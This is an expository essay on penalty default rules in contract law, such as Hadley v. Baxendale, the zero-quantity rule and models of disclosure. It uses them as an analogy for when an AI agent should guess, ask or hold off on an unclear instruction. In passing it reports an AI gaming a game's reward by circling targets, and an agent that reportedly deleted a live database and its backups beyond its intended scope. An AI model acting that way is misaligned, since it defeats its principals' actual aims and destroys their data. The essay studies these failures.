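# Penalty default rules and information-forcing as a model for when an AI should ask for clarification

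## Gaps in contracts and gaps in instructions

A penalty default is a legal rule that fills a gap in a contract with a term that one party, usually the better-informed one, dislikes. It is meant to make that party propose a different term before the contract is made, and so reveal information the other side lacks. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named the device in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), and the usual illustration is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case about a late delivery. Many writers prefer the name "information-forcing default". A penalty default differs from a penalty clause, which sets a sum that a party must pay for breaking the contract.

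Instructions to AI systems also have gaps. A manager who tells an AI assistant to book her a flight to Chicago on Monday may leave out the time, the airport and the most she will pay. The assistant can guess, ask her, or leave the booking undone until she specifies what she wants. Penalty defaults suggest a reason to leave it undone, since the manager, who has the missing information, then has a motive to supply it. The question is when, if ever, an AI should decline to guess and make the person specify.

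### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call a contract that fixes each party's rights and duties in every possible state of affairs a "complete contingent contract." No real contract does this, as Craswell (1998) notes in *Contract Law*, and even short agreements that look complete are usually far from complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Presumably the parties did not mean the seller to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete.

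Ayres and Gertner distinguish two causes of gaps in contracts. The first is that negotiating and drafting a term takes time and legal fees, which may not be worth it for an unlikely event. The second is strategic silence. A party may know that a term is missing but keep quiet because raising the subject would reveal something that makes the deal worse for it. For example, a buyer who would lose a lot of money if a machine arrived late may not tell the seller, in case the seller raises the price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also list lack of foresight.

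What a court should do about a gap depends on why the gap exists. If the parties left a term out to save money, supplying the term they had in mind helps them and lets future parties safely leave it out too. If one party hid something, doing the same rewards the hiding. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes another kind of gap, in which both sides know they disagree but would rather sign than fight about it. Contracts that promise "best efforts" are often vague for this reason. A court that fills such a gap sides with one party in a disagreement that both chose to leave unsettled. Neither side kept a secret, so a rule designed to bring out secrets is less useful here.

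A judge who reads a contract with no clause on late delivery cannot tell from the omission alone whether the parties forgot the issue, chose to save the effort of addressing it, or concealed something. Arbel and Hoffman concede that these categories overlap. Parties can fail to think about a risk, for example, because they chose to save the effort of doing so.

### Default rules and mandatory rules

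Any legal system that enforces contracts needs some rule for gaps in them. Craswell points out that even refusing to enforce incomplete contracts would be such a rule, since it would settle that the parties owe each other nothing.

A default rule fills a gap in a contract unless the parties provide otherwise. Parties "contract around" a default rule when they replace it with an express term. They cannot change a mandatory rule by agreement. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales and other commercial dealings that US states have enacted with local variations, contains both kinds of rule.

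Good faith is mandatory. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 1-304*, that state's version of the provision, imposes an obligation of good faith in the performance and enforcement of every contract within the Code. The New York State Senate's *Variation by Agreement*, the text of section 1-302, lets parties vary most of the Code's provisions but forbids them to disclaim good faith, diligence, reasonableness or care, so a clause that frees the seller from acting in good faith has no effect. The parties may agree on standards for measuring whether someone has met those duties, as long as the standards are not manifestly unreasonable.

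The warranty of merchantability works the other way. When a merchant sells goods of the kind it deals in, section 2-314 adds to the contract a promise that the goods are merchantable, meaning among other things that they are fit for their ordinary purposes and would pass without objection in the trade. The New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014) allows this promise to be excluded or modified. A person who buys a toaster from an appliance shop therefore gets the warranty without mentioning it, unless the shop uses the right words to exclude it. The New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014) requires the exclusion to mention merchantability and, if it is in writing, to be conspicuous, though phrases such as "as is" or "with all faults" are normally enough too. A rule that specifies which words or acts suffice to replace a default is called an altering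 rule.

An implied warranty can be a default in one sale and mandatory in another. Under federal law, a supplier who gives a consumer a written warranty cannot disclaim the implied ones (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Implied warranties*, 2023).

### What the parties would have wanted

Courts have long said that they fill gaps with the term the parties would have chosen. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to market her name in return for a share of the profits, but Wood did not expressly promise to do any marketing. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Wood owed reasonable efforts. He reasoned partly from the rest of the deal. Because Wood's rights were exclusive and the designer earned only when he made sales, she would get nothing if he did no work. English judges pursue the same aim by imagining an officious bystander who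 suggests the missing term during the negotiations. They read the term into the contract if both parties would have cut him off with an impatient "Oh, of course!"

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, tells courts to fill a gap with a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. Arbel and Hoffman report that, under its commentary, a court first considers what the document means and how likely the parties would have been to use a given term. The court turns to community standards of fairness only where there was in fact no agreement.

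Applied to a whole class of contracts, the approach yields a majoritarian default, the term most parties would have chosen. Craswell gives two arguments for it, both about the cost of writing terms. If writing a term costs too much, the parties will live with whatever rule the law provides, so they get a good rule only if the law makes it the default. If they could afford to write the term, a default that matches their wishes saves them the expense.

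Parties want different terms, and the term most of them want is not always the cheapest default. Suppose that 60 pairs of parties want term A and 40 want term B. The pairs that want A use standard forms and can write it in for $1 each, while those that want B would each have to spend $10. If A is the default, the 40 pairs that want B spend $400 in total, whereas if B is the default, the 60 pairs that want A spend $60. The minority's term is the better default here, so a lawmaker needs to know both how large each group is and what it costs each group to contract around a rule.

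A court could avoid the choice by tailoring the rule to what the two parties in each case would have wanted. Craswell points out that tailored rules tend to be vague, and that vague rules bring more litigation, more errors and less certainty about the outcome. Many scholars have also doubted that a judge can work out what two particular parties would have wanted from a document that lacks the relevant term.

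Arbel and Hoffman tested that doubt. They hid a negotiated term in real, signed contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text and a scenario in which the term would matter. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and large language models 88%, and the models also did well on more than 100 further contracts. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

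This is good evidence that an informed guess can often recover what people meant, and because it concerns language models, it bears on AI assistants too. But the models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, and right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something idiosyncratic. The errors therefore fell mostly on people with unusual wishes, whom a majoritarian default also serves badly. Every hidden term was also one the parties had agreed on and written down. When parties deliberately leave a disagreement open, or never consider the matter, there is no hidden answer to recover.

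Lawmakers who set a penalty default hope that the parties will replace it, whereas they hope most parties will keep a majoritarian default. They don't try to make a penalty default match anyone's wishes. Craswell warns that the parties may forget to replace it and end up with a rule that nobody chose for its merits.

### An instruction as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this theory to AI. In their paper, the contract corresponds to the reward function, a formula that assigns a value to each action an AI system might take in each situation. The system learns how to behave from these values. Designers intend the reward function to capture what people care about, but they regularly fall short. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the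 race.

The two authors argue that such failures are routine and largely unavoidable, for many of the reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers cannot think of every situation, and further engineering costs money, as further drafting does. No one knows how to train a system to pursue some goals, much as some contract terms are useless because no court could verify whether a party had met them. Designers may also release a system and plan to revise its rewards later, as business partners sign a short agreement and expect to renegotiate.

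Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, borrowed from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with no clause about vases, would walk around it. Her contract has implied terms as well as express ones, and she knows that if she breaks the vase she may lose money, her job, her reputation or her peace of mind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human purposes will have to give machines a similar ability to interpret the norms around a task. A fixed rule against breaking things would be inadequate, because if the boxes hold medical supplies for trauma patients, most people would sacrifice the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the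 patients.

A worker doesn't need to ask whether she may smash the vase. Nearly everyone would fill that gap in the instructions the same way, and asking would only annoy her employer. But suppose there are two stacks of boxes and the employer has said "move the boxes". He knows which stack he means, but she can't work it out from social norms.

Penalty defaults depend on a weak part of the analogy between contracts and instructions, which is that people leave gaps for strategic reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that people do not bargain with machines over rewards as they do over contracts, and that an AI and its designer in principle share a goal. Strategic reasons for silence therefore carry over less readily than the others. A buyer may conceal her losses from a seller who would charge her more, but she has little reason to conceal from her own assistant which flight she wants.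 More often she has forgotten to mention it, found it tedious to type, or not yet decided. A rule that works by penalizing silence may do much less when the silence is not strategic.

Later writers have applied the analogy to everyday use rather than training. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, treat a user's prompt as an implicit proposal of a contract, which the model accepts or rejects by what it does next. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In his example, a user (the principal, in legal terms) tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not identify the platform, the customers or the permissible means of selling to them. A human agent in that position has a duty to infer reasonably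 what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to seek clarification. Kolt also notes that a principal who must keep answering questions loses some of the benefit of delegating. Agency law fits an AI assistant more closely than the law of sales, because the assistant is supposed to act in the principal's interest.

### Guess, ask or decline to guess

An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs to know to do what the principal wants. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that run software systems, divides this into the operation (what to do), the object (what to do it to) and the scope (how far to go). The paper cites a 2026 incident at PocketOS. An AI agent was reportedly working on a task that the user meant for the staging environment, a test copy of the system, but the instruction did not limit the agent to that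 environment. The agent deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives a milder example. A user tells an AI agent, "give Sarah a bonus". The company employs more than one Sarah, and the user hasn't specified an amount or a reason. The agent has three possible responses.

The AI can guess, and pay the most likely Sarah a typical sum. *Designing for Doubt* describes this as turning missing information into a decision made on the user's behalf, which is harmless if the guess is right and awkward to reverse if it is wrong. Ji and colleagues found that agents with incomplete instructions mostly guess.

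Before acting, the agent can ask its principal a clarifying question to settle what the instruction means, such as "Do you mean Sarah Chen or Sarah Okafor, and how much?"

The agent can also decline to guess and leave the payment undone until the user names the person and the amount. Meanwhile, it can finish the other work, such as drafting the letter. If the user doesn't reply, an agent that only asked may act on its best guess after an hour, while one that declines to guess will still not have paid anyone by Friday.

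Some researchers draw these lines elsewhere. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, counts an agent as abstaining if it asks for the missing detail or says it cannot proceed without it, but not if it silently picks an option. Ji and colleagues sort inaction into clarification, refusal and deferment. Declining to guess also differs from refusing a request as harmful, because the agent would do the task if it had the specification.

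Guessing resembles a majoritarian default because the AI supplies what most people in the user's position would want. Declining to guess resembles a penalty default because it leaves the user with a result she does not want, an unpaid bonus, which she can change by supplying the missing information. Courts have no close equivalent to asking. A judge encounters the gap after a dispute has begun, when each side has a motive to misremember what it wanted. An AI usually encounters it while the user can still answer honestly in a few words. Anyone who wants an AI to decline to guess therefore has to explain why a plain question would not get the same information with less trouble.

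## How a penalty default makes people disclose

Ayres and Gertner built their theory on two rules. Under the first, courts refuse to enforce a sales contract that states no quantity. The second limits what a customer can recover for a late delivery if the customer never mentioned that a delay would be unusually costly. Both rules give people a reason to disclose information before they sign, but the information is for different audiences and the penalties for silence differ.

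### A missing price and a missing quantity

Suppose a bakery signs a contract to buy 500 sacks of flour from a mill, and the contract doesn't mention a price. A court will normally enforce it anyway. Under *Open price term*, Maine's version of UCC section 2-305, the bakery owes a reasonable price at the time for delivery. The same rule applies if the two sides left the price to be agreed later and then failed to agree. The contract fails only if they did not intend to be bound until they had fixed a price.

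Now suppose the contract states the price per sack but not the number of sacks. The Maine Legislature's *Formal requirements*, section 2-201, requires a signed record for sales of goods for $500 or more. The record may omit or misstate other terms, but a court will not enforce the contract beyond the quantity the record shows. If the record shows no quantity, the court has nothing to enforce, which Ayres and Gertner describe as a default quantity of zero.

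Most parties wouldn't have chosen a quantity of zero, since people who sign a contract for flour intend to exchange some. The rule is also unusual in a code that otherwise readily allows incomplete contracts. Under the New York State Senate's *Formation in General*, section 2-204, a contract can be valid with several terms open, as long as the parties intended to make a contract and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy.

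According to Ayres and Gertner, the law treats price and quantity differently because a court can estimate a missing price more easily than a missing quantity. A court can look up what flour sold for that week and get close to the price the parties would have set. But it has no similar way to find out how many sacks this bakery wanted, which depends on the bakery's ovens, customers and stocks, and by the time of the trial the owner has a reason to name whatever number now suits her. The parties could easily have written "500" in the contract. The zero-quantity rule makes them do so instead of leaving the work to a court that the public pays for.

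The exceptions in section 2-201 mostly fit this explanation. A court will enforce an otherwise deficient contract if the defendant admits in court that it was made, but only up to the quantity admitted. It will also enforce the contract for goods that the buyer has already accepted, or for which the seller has accepted payment. In these cases the court can easily learn a quantity from another source. Another exception protects a seller who has begun making goods specially for the buyer that would be hard to sell to anyone else.

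A 2023 Michigan case, *MSSC, Inc v. Airboss Flexible Products Co* (summarized by Justia), shows how strict the rule can be. MSSC bought parts from Airboss under a purchase order labelled "blanket". The trial court and the court of appeals held that this word was a quantity term, but the state's supreme court reversed them. The law firm Miller Canfield reports that a promise to buy all the parts MSSC required, or everything Airboss produced, would have been enough. The word "blanket" committed MSSC to no particular amount or share, and outside evidence could not fill the gap, so Airboss was free to stop accepting orders at any time.

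The court of appeals had relied on its own decisions from 1986 and 2020, so MSSC had some reason to think its wording was enough. A penalty default leads people to write a missing term only if they realize it is missing and know what wording would be enough to supply it.

### The broken shaft

*Hadley v. Baxendale* began at a flour mill in Gloucester Docks. Conway-Jones (2016) relates in *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History* that Joseph and Jonah Hadley had the mill built in 1850, and that it stopped in 1853 when the crank shaft of a steam engine broke. The engine's makers in Greenwich needed the broken shaft as a pattern for a new one, so the Hadleys paid a little over £2 to send it with the carriers Pickford & Co., whose senior partner was Joseph Baxendale.

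Pickford's clerk had said that a shaft handed in before noon would reach Greenwich the next day, but it took a week. Bebchuk and Shavell (1991), in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*, recount that the shaft reached London on time and then sat there for several days before Pickford's sent it on by canal with a load of iron goods addressed to the same firm.

The Hadleys sued for the profits they lost while the mill stood idle, and a jury awarded them damages. The Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial. Its judgment in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, which Baron Alderson delivered in 1854, allows damages for two kinds of loss. The first is loss that arises naturally, in the usual course of things, from such a breach. The second is loss that both parties may reasonably be supposed to have contemplated, when they made the contract, as the probable result of a breach.

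The Hadleys' lost profits neither arose naturally from the delay nor were a loss both parties would have contemplated when they made the contract. Alderson reasoned that a miller who sends off a broken shaft may have a spare, or may have other machinery out of order, so a delay in carrying the shaft would not usually keep a mill from working. The Hadleys' circumstances were special, and the court found that they had never told Pickford's about them.

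That finding is hard to reconcile with the report of the case, which records that the Hadleys' servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must go immediately. Bebchuk and Shavell concede that the facts are not entirely straightforward. They also tried to learn whether Pickford's sold guaranteed delivery at a higher price in the 1850s, but a historian of the firm knew of no surviving records that would show this. They think it likely that the staff in London knew nothing about the mill, whatever the clerk in Gloucester had heard. The standard example of a customer who failed to disclose may therefore involve an employee who was told but did not pass the message on. Disclosure helps only if the information reaches whoever decides how much care to take.

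Alderson justified the rule by arguing that the parties might have agreed special terms about damages if the carrier had known of the special circumstances, and that it would be unjust to deprive them of that chance. Economists later pointed out that the rule gives a shipper with a lot at stake a reason to say so, because the carrier owes only the ordinary loss unless the shipper has told it about a larger one. Once told, the carrier can charge more and take more care.

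Courts throughout the common law world have followed *Hadley*, and Bebchuk and Shavell report that France has the same rule. They say German law starts from liability for the whole loss.

### Two audiences for the missing information

Ayres and Gertner argue that the right penalty depends on whether the court or the other party needs the information. The bakery and the mill both know how many sacks they agreed on, but the court does not. In *Hadley*, the shipper knows what a delay would cost, but the carrier does not.

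When a court needs to know the quantity, refusing to enforce a contract that omits it works well because both parties stand to lose the deal. Each has a reason to write the quantity down, and either one can do it.

A penalty on one side alone would invite opportunism by the other. Suppose the law let the buyer name any missing quantity after the fact. The bakery would try to leave the number blank, so that it could demand 5,000 sacks if the market price of flour rose above the contract price and none if the price fell. If courts instead refuse to enforce a contract with no quantity, the bakery can't do this. Either side can still walk away from a deal that has turned out badly, as Airboss could, but if neither knows beforehand which of them will want to leave, both have a motive to write the number down.

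A cap on damages burdens only the shippers with large losses, who are the ones with something to disclose. Refusing to enforce the contract would be a poor way to inform the carrier, because it would penalize the carrier for leaving out a fact it doesn't know. It would also make every shipper describe its business, including the many with nothing unusual to report.

However, the carrier can also exploit the cap. The carrier owes less when shippers stay silent, so it has little reason to remind them to speak and some reason to deny that they did. It may also break the contract on purpose. Posner (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, points out that a seller who expects to pay only average damages will breach whenever it gains more than that, even if the buyer loses far more. For example, a carrier that can earn 50 by diverting a wagon and owes only 10 for the delay will divert it, even if the shipper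 loses 200.

An AI assistant with an unclear instruction is in the carrier's position because it needs the missing information to do the job well. But declining to guess looks more like the zero-quantity rule, since the unclear part of the task stays undone until the user clarifies it. The assistant would follow *Hadley* more closely if it did what most users would want and left those with unusual wishes to say so. Most users would then not need to say anything, but the others would have to realize that their wishes were unusual.

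### One hundred shippers

A shipper may keep quiet even when disclosing would save far more than it costs, because disclosing changes the price and the shipper may not get to keep the saving.

Suppose that out of 100 shippers, ninety would each lose 10 if their goods arrived late, and the other ten would each lose 200. Carriers know these proportions but can't tell which shipper is which. Ordinary care costs a carrier 1 per shipment and leaves a 10% risk of delay. Extra care costs 5 and leaves a 2% risk. Telling the carrier how much it would lose from a delay costs a shipper 2 in time and paperwork. Carriers compete, so they charge what a shipment costs them on average, including the damages they expect to pay.

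The cost of each shipment is the cost of care plus the average loss from delay:

| | Ordinary care | Extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss shipper | 1 + 10% of 10 = 2 | 5 + 2% of 10 = 5.2 |
| High-loss shipper | 1 + 10% of 200 = 21 | 5 + 2% of 200 = 9 |

Low-loss shipments should therefore get ordinary care and high-loss shipments extra care.

Suppose first that the carrier is liable for a shipper's full loss, whether or not the shipper mentioned it. If no shipper discloses their potential loss, the average loss from a delay is 29. Counting both care and expected liability, ordinary care for everyone costs the carrier 1 + 2.9 = 3.9 per shipment, and extra care costs 5 + 0.58 = 5.58. The carrier therefore takes ordinary care and charges everyone 3.9.

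This suits the high-loss shippers, who collect 200 if their goods are late. If one of them disclosed its high potential loss, the carrier would take extra care and charge 9, and the shipper would pay 11 in all. The total cost of that shipment would fall from 21 to 11, but the shipper would be 7.1 worse off than if it had said nothing and paid 3.9. The low-loss shippers cover the difference by each paying 3.9 for a shipment that costs 2. Together they overpay by 171, the same amount that the high-loss shippers underpay.

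A low-loss shipper could avoid paying 3.9 by telling the carrier that its losses are small and agreeing to limit its damages to 10. But it would then pay 2 for carriage and 2 for speaking, a total of 4. So everyone stays silent, and the total cost is 390. Economists call this outcome pooling, because shippers of different types make the same choice and the carrier can't distinguish them.

Suppose the law caps damages at 10 unless the shipper speaks up. The carrier charges silent shippers 2. A high-loss shipper who stays silent pays that 2 and has a 10% chance of bearing the remaining 190, for an average total of 21. Speaking costs it 11, so all ten high-loss shippers speak, and the carrier can infer that the other 90 have little to lose. This outcome is called separating because shippers' choices reveal their types. The 90 low-loss shipments cost 180 and the ten high-loss ones cost 110. The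 total of 290 is 100 less than under full liability.

The carrier could instead ask every shipper about its losses. Shippers would answer honestly if their answers fixed the damages. Otherwise, a high-loss shipper could claim a small loss, pay the low price and still collect 200. But even with honest answers, 100 answers at 2 each would bring the total to 470, which is more than the 390 it costs to leave the carrier ignorant. A law making contracts unenforceable unless they stated the shipper's loss would also cost 470 if everyone complied. The cap is cheaper because only the 10 high-loss shippers have to disclose their losses, and the carrier can infer that the other 90 have low losses.

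The cap makes high-loss shippers speak only if speaking costs them no more than 12, because extra care reduces the cost of a high-loss shipment from 21 to 9. If speaking costs more, they stay silent even under the cap, each bears an average cost of 21, and the total goes back to 390. Silence is more likely when the carrier has market power, because it can raise the price for those who speak by more than the extra care costs.

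### When the cap does better and when it does worse

The example is a simple version of Bebchuk and Shavell's model. In theirs, sellers can spend any amount on precautions, and each further dollar reduces the risk of breach by less than the one before. A minority of buyers, a share α, place a high value *h* on performance, and the rest place a low value on it. Buyers know their own values, but sellers don't. A buyer's statement of its value costs the two sides a total of *k*. Nobody gains by lying, because the statement sets the limit on damages and the buyer must still prove its loss in court.

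Disclosure is worthwhile if its cost, α*k* per buyer, is less than the benefit of giving each buyer the right level of care. Bebchuk and Shavell find that whenever this is so, the cap leads to the best possible outcome, because high-value buyers disclose their type and sellers match their care to each type. Full liability never does as well. Either everyone stays silent, or the low-value buyers, who are the majority, disclose their type to get a lower price. In the second case sellers learn the same facts, but more buyers have to disclose.

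In their example, 80% of buyers value performance at $50 and 20% value it at $500. Matching care to each type is worth $10 per buyer, and it costs a buyer $3 to state their type. Under the cap, only the high-value buyers state their type, and communication costs average 60 cents per buyer. Under full liability, only the low-value buyers do, and the average is $2.40. The cap is better by $1.80 per buyer, entirely because communication costs are lower.

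When disclosure is not worth its cost, the cap always does worse than the ideal. High-value buyers speak if

*k* < [*p*(*H*)*h* − *H*] − [*p*(*L*)*h* − *L*],

where *H* and *L* are what a seller spends on high and low care, and *p* is the resulting chance of performance. The right-hand side is what a high-value buyer gains when it gets high care instead of low care. But a seller who was liable for full losses and knew nothing about its buyers would take an intermediate level of care, suited to the average buyer. The cap makes silence worse for high-value buyers than the seller's ignorance alone would, and so they sometimes speak when it would be cheaper for everyone if they didn't.

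The shippers can illustrate this too if carriers have a third option, medium care, which costs 2 and leaves a 6% risk of delay. An ignorant carrier with full liability will choose it, because the cost per shipment is 2 + 6% of 29 = 3.74. The total cost for all 100 shippers then depends on the cost of speaking as follows:

| Cost of speaking | Damages capped at 10 | Full liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 (high-loss shippers speak) | 360 (low-loss shippers speak) |
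| 2 | 290 (high-loss shippers speak) | 374 (silence) |
| 11 | 380 (high-loss shippers speak) | 374 (silence) |
| 15 | 390 (silence) | 374 (silence) |

The cap saves a lot when disclosure costs little. When disclosure costs 11, the cap leads people to disclose information that is worth less than it costs to convey. When it costs 15, no one discloses, and carriers take too little care because their liability is too low.

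Full liability can also produce too much disclosure. If disclosing costs 1.5, the low-loss shippers disclose to avoid subsidizing the others, and the total cost is 405, compared with 374 if no one disclosed.

Posner raises a more basic objection. The case for the cap depends on high-loss shippers being a minority, and he sees no reason to assume they are. If there are 50 shippers of each type and speaking costs 2, the total cost is 650 under either rule, because the high-loss shippers speak under the cap and the low-loss ones speak under full liability. With 90 high-loss shippers and ten low-loss ones, full liability costs less, at 850 against 1,010 for the cap. Posner concludes that the theory doesn't clearly favour either rule, and he doubts that courts can reliably tell which conditions hold.

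Bebchuk and Shavell answer that losses vary along a continuous scale, so the cap can always be set high enough that only a minority of losses exceed it. This is a fair reply for a legislature that can choose the cap, but it is less help to a judge who has to decide what counts as an ordinary loss in a trade he doesn't know well. With a high cap, some shippers whose losses are far below it will also want to disclose their losses to get a discount. Bebchuk and Shavell later defended the model against another critic, Adler, in *Reconsidering Contractual Liability and the Incentive to Reveal Information* (1999).

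The cap has a clearer advantage when carriers don't know that high-loss shippers exist. Under full liability, such carriers would charge everyone the low price and take ordinary care with everything. Low-loss shippers would have no discount to seek, so nobody would disclose anything and the carriers would never find out. Under the cap, a high-loss shipper still has a reason to come forward. A penalty default can therefore bring out facts that a carrier would never have known to ask about.

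The shipper has to disclose its large loss before the parties agree a price. If it could wait, it would secure the low price first and disclose the loss later, perhaps after the goods had left without a special label. Bebchuk and Shavell therefore think the cap should apply unless the shipper discloses when it makes the contract. They make a partial exception for a buyer who learns something new afterwards. They think this buyer should pass the information on as soon as possible, and will often have a reason to do so even if that means renegotiating the price.

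A penalty default can do some good even when no one discloses anything, because some high-loss shippers will respond to the cap by protecting themselves. Suppose a miller can buy a spare shaft for 5, which reduces his loss from 200 to 10. He will pay 7 in all for the spare and ordinary carriage, which is less than the 11 it would cost him to disclose. Under full liability in the original example, he would not buy the spare, because full cover would cost him only 3.9.

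Bebchuk and Shavell expect the choice of rule to matter little when parties negotiate a contract at length, because adding a clause about liability takes almost no extra work. They think it matters much more in quick, routine dealings, such as ordering a minor service by telephone. Under full liability, many of these calls would need an extra exchange to establish that the customer has nothing unusual at stake.

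## Do penalty defaults exist, and do they work?

The cap on shippers' damages works in theory, but scholars disagree about how much that matters for real contract law. This is partly because they are arguing over three separate claims: that contract law contains penalty defaults, that a penalty default could do better than other rules, and that a lawmaker could know enough to set one. For example, a penalty default might exist and do harm, or be a good idea that no legislature has the information to carry out.

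Much of the argument goes back to a 2006 symposium in the Florida State University Law Review. Eric Posner, the legal scholar who had earlier doubted the case for the cap in *Hadley*, denied that penalty defaults exist. The economist Eric Maskin set that question aside as empirical and asked whether there was a good theoretical reason to have them. Ayres answered both.

### Whether contract law contains any

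Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, describes a penalty default as a rule that runs counter to what the parties would have agreed. She counts about twenty earlier articles with penalty defaults as a central topic. Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". If Posner is right, all of those articles were about rules that don't exist.

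Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that penalty defaults exist and should exist. He defines them by their effect, as rules that induce parties to reveal information they would otherwise keep private. His first example is a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so a lender who wants to charge more must say so. He later wrote, in *Regulating Opt-Out*, that his reply had discussed dozens of applications in scholarship and in law.

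The two definitions can classify *Hadley* differently. In his earlier entry on contract remedies, which FindLaw reproduces, Posner pointed out that any carrier can foresee that some shippers have more at stake than others. He concluded that when courts call a loss unforeseeable, they mean it is considerably larger than the average loss from that kind of breach. On this reading, the rule covers ordinary losses and excludes exceptional ones. Ninety of the hundred shippers in the earlier example would choose that limit because it gets them a lower price. The cap is then a majoritarian default and needs no special category to explain it. On Ayres's definition, the rule is a penalty default because it makes the other ten disclose their higher stakes, regardless of what the ninety would have chosen.

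The zero-quantity rule is harder to explain as a majoritarian default. But a sceptic could say that a court with no basis for choosing a quantity has to dismiss the case, and isn't trying to make anyone disclose anything. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, say that a court can always respond to a gap by either dismissing the contract as indefinite or choosing a term itself.

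Boardman notes that people may differ about whether the courts that apply a rule must recognize it as a penalty default for it to count as one, or whether its effect is enough. Her own candidate is the rule that courts construe an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. This rule meets even the stricter test, because many courts openly regard it as a punishment that should lead to clearer drafting.

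Schwartz and Scott object that Ayres's definition is too broad. Parties reveal something whenever they replace a default, even an ordinary one. For example, a bakery and a mill that write "$30 a sack" tell a court what price they agreed on, but nobody would call the reasonable-price rule a penalty default. Schwartz and Scott propose asking whether the disclosure lets the parties perform the contract more efficiently. *Hadley* passes this test, because a carrier that knows about a large loss can take more care. The Wisconsin statute probably doesn't, because a borrower who learns the interest rate can look for a cheaper loan, but the disclosure doesn't change how the lender performs the original one. The test also seems to exclude the zero-quantity rule, one of Ayres and Gertner's two original examples, because writing the quantity down informs only the court.

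The disagreement over whether penalty defaults exist is therefore largely about definitions. Some rules clearly give people a reason to disclose information, which is all Ayres's definition requires. It is much less clear that courts adopted these rules to encourage disclosure, or that most parties would have rejected them.

### Whether one could do better than other rules

*Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (Geis 2005) gives an example in which a lawmaker would be wrong to ignore penalty defaults and look for the majority's preference. That approach would work if the cap in *Hadley* helped only where most shippers wanted it anyway.

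Out of 100 buyers, 65 value performance at $500 and 35 value it at $50. Sellers can take low, medium or high care, as follows:

| Care | Cost | Chance of performance | Net value to a $500 buyer | Net value to a $50 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 | 40% | $195 | $15 |
| Medium | $25 | 60% | $275 | $5 |
| High | $100 | 80% | $300 | −$60 |

Sellers who can't distinguish high-value buyers from low-value buyers take medium care for all of them. A high-value buyer would gain $25 from high care instead, and a low-value buyer would gain $10 from low care. Geis assumes that speaking costs a high-value buyer $10 and a low-value buyer $15.

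The majority prefers full liability. Under that rule, only low-value buyers have a reason to speak, but speaking would cost them $15 and gain them $10, so they stay silent and everyone gets medium care. The total value is $18,050. Under the *Hadley* cap, high-value buyers speak because they spend $10 to gain $25. Sellers then match their care to each type, and the total rises to $19,375. The cap would also do better if speaking cost every buyer the same amount, between $10 and $25.

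So a penalty default that most parties dislike can be better than the rule they prefer, but punishing silence may not be the best way to get people to speak. *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* (Maskin, 2006) proposes rewarding disclosure instead. A carrier could promise every shipper full compensation for any loss and charge slightly less to those who announce how much a delay would cost them. Since shippers are fully covered either way, they lose nothing by announcing it. They all take the discount, and the carrier learns what each of them has at stake.

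Suppose the hundred shippers in the earlier example could announce their losses for free. Matching care to each type would cost the carrier an average of 2.70 per shipment. It could charge 2.70 to shippers who announced their losses and 2.80 to those who didn't. A high-loss shipper would have no reason to understate its losses, because the discount would be the same whatever it announced. The total cost would be 270, the same as under the cap if speaking were free. Unlike the cap, the discount would protect a shipper who forgot to speak, and carriers could offer it without any change in the law. Schwartz and Scott see this as a theoretical difficulty for penalty defaults in general, because parties who can easily arrange for disclosure themselves don't need a rule that forces it.

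They also ask whether the scheme would still work if credible announcements were costly. In the shipping example, it would not work at the original cost of 2. Knowing everyone's losses reduces the total cost from 390 to 270, a saving of 1.20 per shipment, so carriers couldn't afford a discount that covers the cost of speaking. The discount has to get all 100 shippers to speak, whereas the cap needs only ten.

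Competition could also undermine the discount. The low-loss shippers would pay 2.70 for shipments that cost 2, and a rival carrier could attract them by charging 2 and capping damages at 10 in its standard form. Only the high-loss shippers would stay with the first carrier, which would have to raise its price to 9, and the carriers would have recreated the *Hadley* rule by contract.

The scheme also relies on full compensation. If damages don't fully cover the loss from a late delivery, a shipper has a reason to call every shipment urgent, because exaggerating gets the shipment more care at no extra charge. Under the cap, a shipper has to pay for more care.

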